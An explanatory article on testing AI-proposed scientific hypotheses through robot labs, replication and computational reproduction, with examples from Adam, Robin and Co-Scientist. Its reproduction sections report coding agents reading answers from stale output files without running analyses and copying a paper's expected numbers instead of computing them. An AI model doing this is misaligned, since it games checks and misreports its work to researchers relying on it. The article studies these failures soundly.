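# Automated laboratories and replication as checks on scientific claims made by AI

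## What it means to check an AI's scientific claim by experiment

AI systems now propose scientific hypotheses, and those about cells, chemicals or materials usually need to be tested by experiment. Automated laboratories use robots to run such experiments. Replication means repeating an experiment, by the same team or another, to see whether it gives the same result. Both methods work on any scientific claim, whether a person or a machine made it.

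One such claim comes from Robin, a system of cooperating AI agents that Ghareeb and Chang described in *Robin* (2025). Robin proposed ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use, as a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. It then proposed an experiment on how the drug works, and its analysis of the data pointed to ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves lipids out of cells. In its simplest form, the claim is that ripasudil makes cells of the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer behind the retina, express more ABCA1, meaning that they copy more RNA from the gene.

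To check a claim that a drug changes the expression of the gene ABCA1, someone has to grow the cells, add the drug to some wells and plain solvent to others, wait, extract the RNA, measure how much of it comes from ABCA1 and compare the two groups. The work takes days, uses up materials and produces two averages with some scatter around each. With a mathematical proof, a checker can go through it line by line and reach the same verdict every time. A computer program falls in between, because anyone can run it on test cases in seconds but a pass covers only those cases. Experiments give a weaker answer than either. According to the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), nature varies and instruments have limits, so confirmatory research can make a claim more or less likely to be true but cannot deliver certainty.

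### The verifiable domain

The verifiable domain is the set of questions whose answers people can check reliably, with a reasonable amount of time, effort and money, and without having to trust whoever gave the answer. Whether a finished sudoku is correct is clearly one of them. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei writes that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. He says many scientific hypotheses are also harder to verify than to think up.

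Work done in advance can extend the domain by making later checks easier. Wei's examples are the answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a coding problem. In a laboratory, the equivalent is a measuring procedure that already works. Once a laboratory can measure ABCA1 reliably in these cells, testing each further compound takes little more than a few extra wells.

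AI improves fastest in the verifiable domain because of how developers train it. A language model first learns to imitate text. Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that developers then add reinforcement learning to turn it into a reasoning model. The model attempts set problems, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, names three conditions for this sort of practice: the model can start a new attempt, it can make a great many attempts, and an automated process can reward each one. He uses these conditions to explain why progress is "jagged", with mathematics and code far ahead of strategic or creative work.

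Wei's "verifier's law" is a stronger statement of the same idea. It holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely, with little noise;
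- solutions can be ranked, not only passed or failed.

The ABCA1 claim does well on some of these. Biologists would mostly agree on what counts as a rise in expression, a plate with dozens of wells allows many tests at once, and results can be ranked by the size of the rise. The claim does badly on speed and noise, which matter most for training because a model training on mathematics can receive an enormous number of clean scores in the days it takes to test one plate of cells.

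Wei uses "proportional" loosely in stating the law, as he reports no measurement of the relationship. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far, but he also notes that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the solved benchmarks are a selected sample. The mechanism he offers is more convincing, which is that fast and clean checks allow many training steps, each carrying a lot of information.

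### The laboratory and the closed loop

A wet lab handles physical samples such as cells, liquids and chemicals, rather than computation. An assay is a standard procedure that measures one property of a sample, here the amount of ABCA1 RNA. A control is a sample whose result the experimenters know in advance, included to show that the assay works. For the ABCA1 claim, a control could be a compound already known to raise the gene's expression. If the reading for that compound does not rise, the experimenters cannot conclude anything about ripasudil from the same plate.

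A cloud laboratory is a central automated laboratory that runs experiments customers choose and submit remotely as code. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment based on earlier results, and automated equipment runs it. This cycle is called a closed loop because the results return to the software that designs the next experiment. King (2026), a computer scientist whose group built the first robot scientists, divides the cycle into seven steps in the survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. For ripasudil, the steps are as follows.

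1. The software represents the current state of knowledge, for instance as a probability that ripasudil raises ABCA1 and a rough curve of the effect at each dose.
2. It selects the next experiment, often with a formula that scores the candidates.
3. It translates that choice into a protocol that machines can execute, with volumes, well positions and waiting times.
4. The robots carry out the protocol.
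5. Instruments record the data and software analyses them.
6. The software updates the probability and the curve.
7. The cycle starts again from the new state of knowledge.

A laboratory can complete this loop without testing a hypothesis. For example, it could find the dose that gives the most ABCA1 without anyone asking why the drug works. King therefore reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that also form explanations, derive testable consequences from them and revise them. Automated search has already been used on the cell type in Robin's claim. The review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* lists a 2022 system that optimised the growth of retinal pigment epithelial cells from less specialised ones, and highlights its long handling of mammalian cells without contamination.

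### Adam, Eve and the systems directed by language models

The robot scientist project began with a semi-automated system, published in 2004, that rediscovered known functions of yeast genes. Its successor, Adam, was a room-sized system with a freezer, incubators, liquid handlers, plate readers and robot arms. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) dates Adam's commissioning to the end of 2005. Adam first repeated the 2004 experiments with full automation and did slightly better than the original system. King's group published Adam's new findings in 2009.

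Adam worked on "locally orphan" enzymes, which biologists know yeast has because the reactions they catalyse take place, but whose genes are unknown. The *Supporting Online Material* to the 2009 publication describes how Adam searched its logical model of yeast metabolism for reactions without a gene. For each one, it found genes in other organisms that encode the same class of enzyme, searched the yeast genome for similar sequences, and proposed each close match as a hypothesis. For one enzyme, which catalyses a step in making the amino acid lysine, Adam's database had a single annotated gene, from the rat. The yeast genes YER152C, YJL060W and YGL202W resembled it, so Adam hypothesised that each encodes the enzyme.

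It then needed a consequence that it could observe. Adam took a yeast strain lacking the gene and fed it a metabolite, a chemical that lies within two reactions of the enzyme. Write *G* for some feature of the growth curve, such as the growth rate. The effect of the metabolite on each strain is

*D*(deletion) = *G*(deletion strain, with metabolite) − *G*(deletion strain, without)

*D*(normal) = *G*(normal strain, with metabolite) − *G*(normal strain, without)

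and the hypothesis predicts that *D*(deletion) differs from *D*(normal). The subtraction matters. Losing a gene may slow yeast down for many reasons, and an extra nutrient may help any yeast, so growth alone would prove little. A difference between the two effects ties the missing gene to that part of metabolism.

The expected differences were small, because researchers had already found most of the deletions with obvious effects. Adam therefore filled a 96-well plate with 24 repeats of each of the four combinations of strain and medium, arranged so that a warm corner or a dry edge would not affect one combination more than the others. Such repeats within one run, called technical replicates, are used to estimate noise. Plate readers tracked how cloudy each well became. Software fitted growth curves to the readings and tested statistically whether the two effects could be told apart. Adam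 could start up to 1,000 experiments in a day, each typically lasting four days.

Sparkes and colleagues report that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 with a high degree of confidence. People then checked the lysine enzyme by hand. They ran assays of the enzyme's own reaction, which give more direct evidence than growth measurements, and built strains lacking two of the three candidate genes. They concluded that Adam was right about YJL060W and YGL202W and probably right about YER152C. They also searched the literature and found good existing evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses that was missing from Adam's database. Those six served as an accidental control, since the answers were already known. This is decent support for the method, but the manual experiments covered only one of the 13 enzymes, and the people who did them had also built the robot.

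King's group was still developing its second robot scientist, Eve, at the start of 2010 and published results from it in 2015. Eve worked on early drug discovery. King considers it the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories because it was designed to search compounds efficiently, with less emphasis on rival explanations. A later team used Eve to retest published claims about breast cancer cells.

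Language models have since widened what such systems can attempt. Coscientist, from 2023, combined a language model with web search, code execution and laboratory automation to design and perform chemistry experiments. Robin automates more of the reasoning but less of the laboratory work. King's survey lists the lack of a fully automated physical loop as its main limitation, along with a tendency to state falsehoods. Adam could propose only hypotheses of a fixed logical form, pairing a gene with an enzyme, and could mechanically derive a test from each one. Language models write hypotheses as sentences, which King warns may be linguistically plausible but scientifically incoherent. The newer systems can propose far more hypotheses than Adam could, but with no guarantee that each one comes with a test.

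### Four places where the check can fail

Developers score a claim by comparing it with the ground truth, the outcome they treat as correct. In mathematics, the ground truth may be an answer key. Here it is the result of an experiment, which can be wrong. King argues that "nature is honest", meaning that cells do not try to mislead the person studying them, as a rival in business or war might. This rules out deliberate deception by the cells, but at least four other sources of error remain.

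The experiment a lab runs may differ from the one it was meant to run. Software can compile a sound design into the wrong instructions for an instrument, or a robot can fail physically even when the command is right. If a blocked pipette tip never delivers the ripasudil, the data will show no effect of the drug.

An assay may miss what it is meant to detect. Adam used cloudiness as a proxy for growth, and growth as indirect evidence about an enzyme. Its hypothesis about the gene YLR017W was correct, according to the literature, but its own evidence was weak. A likely reason is that yeast has a closely related gene that can compensate when this one is missing.

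A clear result that matches a prediction can still have another explanation. Adam predicted that the gene YIL033C encodes a glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. All 11 metabolites tested affected the strain lacking the gene as predicted, and the probability of so clear a difference arising by chance was below one in 10,000. But there is good evidence that the gene encodes part of a protein kinase that regulates other enzymes, and this role may explain all of Adam's results. Adam's model of metabolism did not include regulation, so it could not generate this alternative hypothesis. The gene may still have both functions.

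A correct result may not generalise beyond the conditions of the experiment that produced it. MCF7 and MDA-MB-231 are both standard breast cancer cell lines, but MCF7 has oestrogen receptors and MDA-MB-231 does not, so a drug that acts through those receptors may change a gene's expression in the first but not the second. Similarly, an increase in ABCA1 in cultured cells would not show that ABCA1 increases in a patient's eye, let alone that the patient's sight improves.

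### Repeatable, reproducible and robust

The usual check is to repeat the experiment, and what this can reveal depends on what changes between runs. *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot* (Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues, 2022) defines a result as repeatable if the same laboratory obtains it again under the same conditions, reproducible if others obtain it under similar conditions, and robust if it still holds when conditions such as the cell line or the protocol change. The National Academies use these terms differently, so readers who consult both sources can easily misread a result.

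| What someone does again | Roper and colleagues | National Academies |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the original data and code | no separate term | reproducibility |
| Repeats the experiment in the same laboratory under the same conditions | repeatable | no separate term |
| Repeats it elsewhere under similar conditions | reproducible | replicability |
| Repeats it with another cell line or protocol | robust | replicability, or generalizability if the context or population differs |

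Repeating a run in the same laboratory exposes accidents, such as a blocked pipette tip, but not a mislabelled bottle that everyone in the building uses. A second laboratory with its own supplies is a better test for that kind of error. Changing the cell line tests how far a result extends, and the result may fail to hold there even if nobody made a mistake. The National Academies therefore warn that one failed replication does not conclusively refute a claim and that one successful replication does not guarantee it is correct.

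Replicating a result is not enough to confirm the explanation for it. In the case of YIL033C, any competent laboratory that repeated Adam's growth experiments would probably see the same differences, but would be no closer to knowing whether the gene encodes a glutaminase. Finding out requires an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results, such as a direct assay of whether the protein breaks down glutamine.

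## Choosing which AI hypotheses to test and stating them so they can fail

Before a laboratory tests an AI's hypotheses, people or software must choose among them and design experiments that could contradict the ones chosen. This section covers how hypotheses are worded first, because there is little point in testing one that no result could contradict.

### From a sentence to a test

Suppose an AI system proposes that "ROCK inhibitors may help the ageing retina clear lipids by increasing ABCA1." ROCK, or Rho kinase, is an enzyme that the drug ripasudil blocks. The hypothesis is plausible, but it doesn't specify a cell type, a dose or how much ABCA1 should rise. If ABCA1 failed to rise in one experiment, a supporter could still argue that a different cell type or a higher dose would have worked.

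Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) give a useful template in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*. They write each hypothesis as A → B, where A is a state the laboratory can produce with its own equipment and supplies, and B is something it can measure. The arrow stands for up to three predictions: producing A leads to B, leaving A out does not, and a different intervention, called a negative control, does not either. Without a negative control, the experimenters cannot tell whether adding anything at all to the cells would have had the same effect.

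The evidence behind the ABCA1 claim has two gaps that a testable version should address. Ghareeb and Chang found the roughly threefold rise in ABCA1 in cells treated with Y-27632, another drug that blocks ROCK, so the claim about ripasudil is an inference from a related compound. The cells were also engulfing small beads, a process called phagocytosis, and Ghareeb and Chang say that any treatment that increases phagocytosis might change the same genes. The version below keeps the timing of Robin's phagocytosis experiments, but its dose and threshold are illustrative.

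| Element | Testable version |
|---|---|
| System | ARPE-19 cells, a standard line of human retinal pigment epithelium |
| Intervention | 10 micromolar ripasudil for one hour, then three more hours with beads |
| Measured quantity | *R* = ABCA1 RNA in treated cells ÷ ABCA1 RNA in cells given only solvent |
| Direction and size | *R* is at least 1.5 |
| Controls | Solvent alone; Y-27632; ripasudil without beads |
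| Result that counts against it | The 95% confidence interval for *R* lies wholly below 1.5 |

The confidence interval is the range of values of *R* that fit the data reasonably well. If the whole interval lies above 1.5, the result supports the claim. If it straddles 1.5, the result is inconclusive and the experiment needs more wells. Y-27632 is the positive control, so the plate counts only if that drug raises ABCA1 again. If ABCA1 rises only in the wells with beads, ripasudil may be acting through phagocytosis.

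The threshold should be the smallest rise that would change what the researchers do next. A prediction of "any increase" is too easy to satisfy, because with enough wells even a 2% rise becomes statistically detectable. The experimenters need to write all of this down before the run, because afterwards they could pick whichever dose, cell line or threshold made the result look best, perhaps without noticing.

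Testing some hypotheses requires several predictions. *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that the yeast gene YGR067C regulates respiration during the diauxic shift, when yeast runs out of glucose and switches to ethanol. "Regulates" is too vague to predict a particular measurement, so the researchers listed the metabolic pathways involved to predict the direct effects of deleting the gene, and used simulations to predict the knock-on effects.

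### Nine hypotheses about yeast

Brunnsåker, senior author King and their colleagues applied their template in an automated laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Their system uses a language model, but the hypotheses came from older methods.

1. The team built a database of about 60,000 relationships between yeast genes, traits, chemicals and metabolism.
2. Software searched it for patterns and wrote them as 735 logic programs. One such program describes cells with reduced resistance to lithium.
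3. A regression compared these programs with earlier measurements of amino acids in thousands of yeast strains, each lacking one gene. It found, for example, that strains with low resistance to lithium tend to contain less arginine.
4. Each link between a program and an amino acid became a candidate hypothesis. There were 1,933 of them, covering 16 amino acids.

These links are correlations. To test one, the system treats the amino acid as the cause of the trait and predicts, for instance, that feeding yeast arginine will restore its resistance to lithium. The language model, GPT-4o, wrote several experimental plans for each hypothesis. A second agent picked the best plan, and a third converted it into a file that machines could execute. The models did poorly with hypotheses that combined several conditions, and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong, which is a serious mistake because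 it turns a failed prediction into a successful one.

The system gave priority to the candidates with the largest regression weights. Experiments with five amino acids (glutamate, arginine, proline, glutamine and lysine) tested seven hypotheses. An eighth came from the results of those experiments, and existing data were enough to check a ninth. All nine were about whether a nutrient changes how well yeast grows under a chemical stress.

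| Nutrient added | Stress | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower |
| Lysine | Concentrated sucrose | Lower | Higher |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | No clear change |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | No clear change |
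| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher |
| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | No clear change |

Three of the nine predictions came true, three went the wrong way and three showed no clear effect. So the system got the direction right for half of the six clear effects, as guessing would on average. Nine cases are too few to show whether the method is better than guessing.

The negative controls also make the positive results less remarkable. For each hypothesis, the system chose as a control an amino acid that the regression had not linked to the trait. In all seven original experiments, the control also had a statistically significant effect. Alanine, for example, almost cancelled the effect of formic acid. Evidently, amino acids often change how yeast copes with stress, so finding an interaction is weak evidence for the hypothesis being tested. The direction of the effect and its size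 relative to the control's are more informative.

The arginine and caffeine hypothesis did best, and was the only one to pass on both accumulation and resistance. Arginine built up inside the cells as predicted, and each extra millimolar cut growth in caffeine by a further 19%, which compounds to about 65% at 5 millimolar. The same amount of alanine cut growth by 32%. However, the original hypothesis was that less arginine makes yeast more resistant. The laboratory added arginine instead, and a response to extra arginine does not guarantee the opposite response to a shortage. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine without building up in the cells, so something made from it may be responsible.

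The failures were still useful. After the formic acid prediction failed, software searched the chemical measurements from that experiment for substances associated with better growth. The highest-ranked one in stock was aminoadipate, which improved growth in formic acid by about 7% per millimolar. Brunnsåker and colleagues say nobody had shown this before, but they caution that both substances are highly toxic to yeast on their own, which may distort the measurement. For the ninth hypothesis, the system found that proline had already been used as a control in formic acid. The stored data showed no loss of resistance, so no new experiment was needed.

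People set the scope of the research and reviewed every plan for safety. They also prepared stock solutions and reference samples, moved some plates between machines, and carried files between computers that were not networked.

### How Robin and Co-Scientist choose candidates

On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published work on two systems that rely much more heavily on language models, Robin from the research organisation FutureHouse and Co-Scientist from Google. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Robin ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and Co-Scientist on Google's Gemini 2.0. Newer models now outperform all three.

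Robin starts with the name of a disease. In their 2025 preprint, Ghareeb and Chang describe how it reviewed 151 papers on dry macular degeneration and proposed ten disease mechanisms, each with a laboratory assay. A language model compared these in pairs and ranked increasing phagocytosis in the retinal pigment epithelium first. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs and wrote a report on each. A language model ranked the drugs, again by comparing them in pairs, on the strength of their rationale, their pharmacology and the quality of the supporting literature.

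The researchers tested the top five drugs and found that Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. Robin had suggested feeding the cells labelled photoreceptor outer segments, the debris that these cells clear in the eye. The researchers used fluorescent beads instead because they already had them, so the experiment tested a slightly different claim. Robin then proposed more drugs based on the results. The researchers tested ten of these, and ripasudil performed better than Y-27632.

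The estimated effect of ripasudil depended on who analysed the data. Robin's data-analysis agent found 7.5 times as much phagocytosis as in untreated cells, whereas the human analysis found 1.75 times. An instrument had measured the cells one by one, and an analyst must decide which readings to count as single living cells. Phagocytosis rose in both analyses, but a prediction that it would at least double would have held only in the agent's. The plan should therefore specify the method of analysis as well as the threshold.

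*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a research goal in ordinary language. Its agents generate hypotheses from the literature, criticise them, group similar ones and revise the best. A ranking agent stages debates between pairs of hypotheses and gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, as in chess. Winning a debate raises a hypothesis's rating, and beating a highly rated one raises it more. Under the usual formula, a hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about three debates in four.

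An Elo rating of this kind predicts which hypothesis a language model will rank higher. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that it is not based on independent ground truth. Other evidence suggests that such rankings are a poor guide to what will work in practice. *HypER* (2025) compared ratings of 15 hypotheses by experts and a language model. The ratings agreed moderately on clarity and impact, with rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.51, but were essentially unrelated on feasibility, at −0.08. Fifteen hypotheses give only a rough estimate, but feasibility is close to what a laboratory needs to know when choosing which hypotheses to test.

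Gottweis and colleagues also asked experts to rank the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other AI models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would average 2.5, so the preference was slight.

### How many candidates passed

Co-Scientist's main laboratory tests concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The system searched 2,300 approved drugs for possible treatments for 34 cancer types, and oncologists reviewed its 30 top-ranked suggestions for this leukaemia. They chose five to test, and three, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, inhibited leukaemia cells. Co-Scientist also searched separately for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease. Experts chose three of these, and one, KIRA6, worked. For liver fibrosis, or scarring, experts chose three of Co-Scientist's top-ranked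 targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in organoids, small clusters of tissue grown from human cells.

| System and task | Tested | Who chose them | Reported as active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, first round | 5 of 30 | Top of the AI's ranking | Y-27632 |
| Robin, second round | 10 | Researchers, from a new AI list | Ripasudil performed best |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs | 5 of 30 | Oncologists | 3 |
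| Co-Scientist, drugs without earlier evidence | 3 | Experts | 1 |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | 3 | Experts | 2 |

Whether a drug counts as active depends on which cells it is tested on. Researchers usually measure a drug's potency by the concentration that halves growth, so a lower number means a stronger effect. For KIRA6 this was 10 nanomolar in KG-1a leukaemia cells and 180 in TK6, a non-leukaemia line included for comparison. That 18-fold gap suggests that some dose could harm the cancer and spare other cells. But the figures for two other leukaemia lines, HL-60 and MOLM-13, were 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 was less toxic to them than to the comparison cells. If the researchers had committed in advance to testing MOLM-13 alone, KIRA6 would have failed the test of selectivity.

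Co-Scientist also proposed seven combinations of drugs that were supposed to be synergistic, meaning that they work better together than their separate effects would suggest. For pairs, the researchers calculated a combination index:

*CI* = *d*₁/*D*₁ + *d*₂/*D*₂

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the doses of the two drugs that together achieve a given effect, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the doses at which each drug would achieve it alone. A value below 1 indicates synergy. Gottweis and colleagues tested the seven combinations in two leukaemia lines. Five were synergistic in MOLM-13 and three in KG-1a. Six were synergistic in at least one line, but only two in both. The success rate is therefore 86% if synergy in one line is enough and 29% if it is required in both, and that definition could have been chosen after seeing the data.

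### Why a success rate needs a comparison

Three of the five leukaemia drugs tested succeeded, but with so few tests, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. The rate also doesn't describe the AI's suggestions in general, because the oncologists picked the five they found most promising. Nobody tested the other 25 drugs in the AI's top 30, so its true success rate on all 30 could be anywhere from 10%, if the untested drugs would all have failed, to 93%, if they would all have worked.

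The share of hypotheses tested can be much smaller. *Hakken* (2026) describes a system that predicts missing links in a database of biomedical knowledge. The system produced almost 3,000 prioritised hypotheses, and experts chose three for an outside contract laboratory to test. Even if all three were confirmed, the results would reveal little about the rest.

Even the number of tests can be hard to establish. Ghareeb and Chang's preprint lists five drug candidates in Robin's first round, but Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, say the team tested ten. Robin's two named successes are also not independent, because both drugs block ROCK. The first, Y-27632, confirmed a known effect, since one of the papers Robin found had already shown that it can increase phagocytosis in these cells. The second extended that effect to a similar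 drug.

A success rate also needs a baseline, because many drugs harm cancer cells in a dish at some dose. If one in five drugs picked at random would pass the leukaemia test, three or more out of five would pass by luck about 6% of the time, and the AI and the oncologists would deserve some credit. If half of all drugs would pass, that chance rises to 50%. The published leukaemia results do not include a matching set of drugs chosen at random, or by oncologists working without the AI, so readers cannot tell which case applies.

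The liver experiments come closer. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Inchai and colleagues, 2025) reported on 14 drugs as a preprint and 25 in its published version. Five of the 25 worked, including two of the three that the AI recommended and three drugs already known to reduce scarring. The known drugs show that the assay can detect a real effect, and the many failures show that passing is not automatic, so the AI's two successes out of three are more impressive than they would be alone. Still, one more failure would have halved the AI's successes, and the study was not designed to compare ways of choosing drugs.

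A natural comparison for Robin is ordinary screening, in which a laboratory tests a large collection of compounds with little theory about which will work. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, had already used this type of human cell to find compounds that increase phagocytosis. Robin needed far fewer tests than a large screen would, which is an advantage if its candidates are as good. Checking that would require testing the best compounds from both methods in the same assay.

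Researchers can also test a system by asking it about a discovery they have made but not yet published. Co-Scientist took two days to produce hypotheses about how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species, and its top-ranked hypothesis matched a team's unpublished laboratory finding. Judging the system by its top-ranked hypothesis kept experts from picking the best candidate afterwards. But the test used only one question, and the researchers who chose it and wrote the background information already knew the answer.

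Larger comparisons are easier where a computer can supply the answers. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) is a pre-registered study, meaning the researchers recorded their plan before collecting the results. It compares hypotheses that went through a selection procedure with ones that a language model generated directly, using benchmarks on designing and tuning machine-learning models. A laboratory could copy this design by drawing equal numbers of candidates from the AI, from specialists and at random, hiding their origin from the people running the assay, and publishing every result. With 20 or 30 candidates in each group, it could detect only a large difference.

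### The case for testing plausible ideas

The developers' argument for these systems does not depend on a high success rate. Ghareeb and Chang point out that the evidence for a new use of an old drug is often in the literature for years before anyone connects it. By 2010, researchers understood well how the cancer drug dabrafenib acts on its target, but it took about ten more years and a large screen to discover that it can protect hearing. An AI that reads across fields might find such connections sooner, and on this view it hardly matters if they look obvious afterwards. Andrew White, one of Robin's developers, told The Scientist in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that he welcomed the comment that the idea looked obvious, because it meant people found it believable.

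Rodriques and colleagues report in a 2026 update that Robin also made a less obvious proposal, to increase phagocytosis by altering the cells' daily rhythm with KL001, an experimental drug that nobody has given to people. They also describe validation in stem cells taken from human retinal pigment epithelium, which are closer to a patient's tissue than a long-established cell line is.

Promising results in cells often do not carry over to animals or patients. Binimetinib, for example, halved the growth of three of the four leukaemia lines at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar, but an earlier phase II trial had found limited benefit in patients whose leukaemia had resisted other treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it earlier in the disease instead, which is reasonable, but the cell experiments did not test that hypothesis. Gottweis and colleagues describe their experiments as a quick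 check before more expensive work, and warn that success in cells does not guarantee success in patients.

Both sides can be right, because a cheap test can be worth running even when most candidates will eventually fail. Whether it is worth running depends on what else the laboratory could have tested with the same money and staff, so the missing comparisons matter. Ripasudil has an advantage because doctors in Japan already use it in the eye to treat glaucoma. Much of the safety evidence therefore exists, but that evidence doesn't show that the drug would slow the loss of sight.

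## Rerunning the data and code before going to the laboratory

When a hypothesis is based on existing data, the easiest check is to analyse those data again. The ABCA1 claim, for example, rests on the rise that Ghareeb and Chang measured in cells treated with Y-27632. Anyone who has the RNA counts and the analysis code can run the code to see whether the rise appears, then change the analysis in reasonable ways to see whether it stays. If the rise turned out to come from a coding error, there would be little reason to test ripasudil.

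Checking a result by computer can mean any of three tasks, and AI agents are not equally good at them.

| Task | What the checker starts with | What a mismatch may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | The original data and code | The reported numbers did not come from this code, or the software has changed since |
| Rebuilding | The original data and a written description of the method | The description leaves out a step, the original code has a mistake, or the checker made one |
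| Testing on new data | The claim, and data that someone else collected | The first result was a fluke or an error, or it does not extend to the new conditions |

### Rerunning the original code

*CORE-Bench* (2024) has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. An agent has to get a paper's code running and then answer questions about the results. At the hardest level, it receives only the code, the data and a README file. The best agent of 2024 scored 60% at the easiest level. At the hardest, it scored 19%, according to Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*. A year later, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) listed GPT-5 at only 27% on the hardest level.

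*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 has since solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version of CORE-Bench's hardest level. Much of the improvement came from the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and read files. GPT-5.4 solved 51% of the tasks with CORE-Bench's own scaffold and 95% with OpenAI's Codex, so the low scores of 2025 were partly due to poor scaffolds. The tasks are easier than reproducing papers in practice in one respect, because they come from papers whose code someone had already managed to run.

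Nadgir and colleagues had to correct the test after agents became good enough for their logs to expose its faults. Fifteen tasks had errors, such as a wrong answer in the key. In 20 tasks, an agent could read the answer from an old output file without running the analysis. Deleting old outputs before an automated check would prevent this. The agents' confidence does not help identify bad runs. In repeated trials, five agents succeeded 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence was no higher when they were right.

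Alizadeh and colleagues used messier data and code, which researchers had posted with 54 social science papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, answered 93% of 221 questions correctly, and Codex answered 62% correctly. Claude Code got every answer right for 78% of the papers, and Codex did so for 36%. Codex often stopped at missing software packages or at file paths that existed only on the original researcher's computer.

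An agent that checks a claim should not know what answer its user hopes for. Ten of the 221 questions could not be answered because the data or code was missing, and both agents correctly said so every time. When they also received the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these questions fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because they tended to copy the expected numbers from the text. Alizadeh and colleagues then added an instruction to try other defensible analyses and choose the results closest to the paper's. With that instruction, Claude Code scored 70% and Codex 60%. With ten questions and three runs, 63% and 70% are only two answers apart, so the instruction made little difference to Claude Code, whose accuracy had already fallen when it saw the paper.

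### Rebuilding the analysis from its description

If the code for the ABCA1 analysis divided by the wrong column, every rerun would repeat the mistake. An agent that writes new code from a description of the method is less likely to make it.

In an early test, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, including the experiments. The researchers divided the work into 8,316 separately graded items. The best agent earned 21% of the marks, and doctoral students in machine learning did better on a subset of the papers.

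Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, worked with 48 economics and political science papers whose results people had already managed to reproduce. One language model extracted the method from each paper and blanked out every number in the results tables. The agents received the method, the raw data and the empty tables. For each coefficient, the number that expresses the size of an effect, the researchers calculated

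*d* = |rebuilt coefficient − published coefficient| ÷ published standard error

and treated a *d* of up to 1.96 as agreement, since the rebuilt value then lies inside the published 95% confidence interval. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in an open-source scaffold, agreed on over 80% of the coefficients it produced and had the right sign for 91%. Guessing "positive" every time would have given 68%.

A single rebuild is still an unreliable basis for judging a paper. When the same agent repeated a rebuild, between a quarter and a third of the coefficients changed by more than 1.96 standard errors. Missing detail in the papers was the largest source of mismatches. For example, one paper did not state which code in the dataset stood for Democrats, so one agent guessed 100 and another guessed 200, which was correct. However, a language model assigned these causes, and people who audited a sample confirmed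 only 33 of 49. Since all 48 papers were known to be reproducible, a failed rebuild here was not evidence against the paper.

Rebuilding is much harder in the natural sciences. Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPERBENCHX*, set 93 tasks in fields such as photonics, chemistry and materials science, where an agent has to build a simulation in specialist software. The evaluators deleted the agent's outputs, ran its code again on a clean machine and marked only what that run produced. Each criterion *i* has a score *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*ᵢ, the weights add up to 1, and the task score is

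*R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

A task counts as fully reproduced if *R* is above 0.9. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 59%, but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 tasks. For 71 of the tasks, none of the ten agents produced a full reproduction. On average, the agents earned about 62% of the marks for building and running the simulations and 43% for validation, which means showing that the output supported the paper's claim. On one optical component, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for running the simulation but 42% for validation. GPT-5.6 Sol marked the criteria that needed judgement and was also one of the ten agents, which is a reason to distrust small gaps between models, though it hardly affects the overall results.

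### Changing the choices

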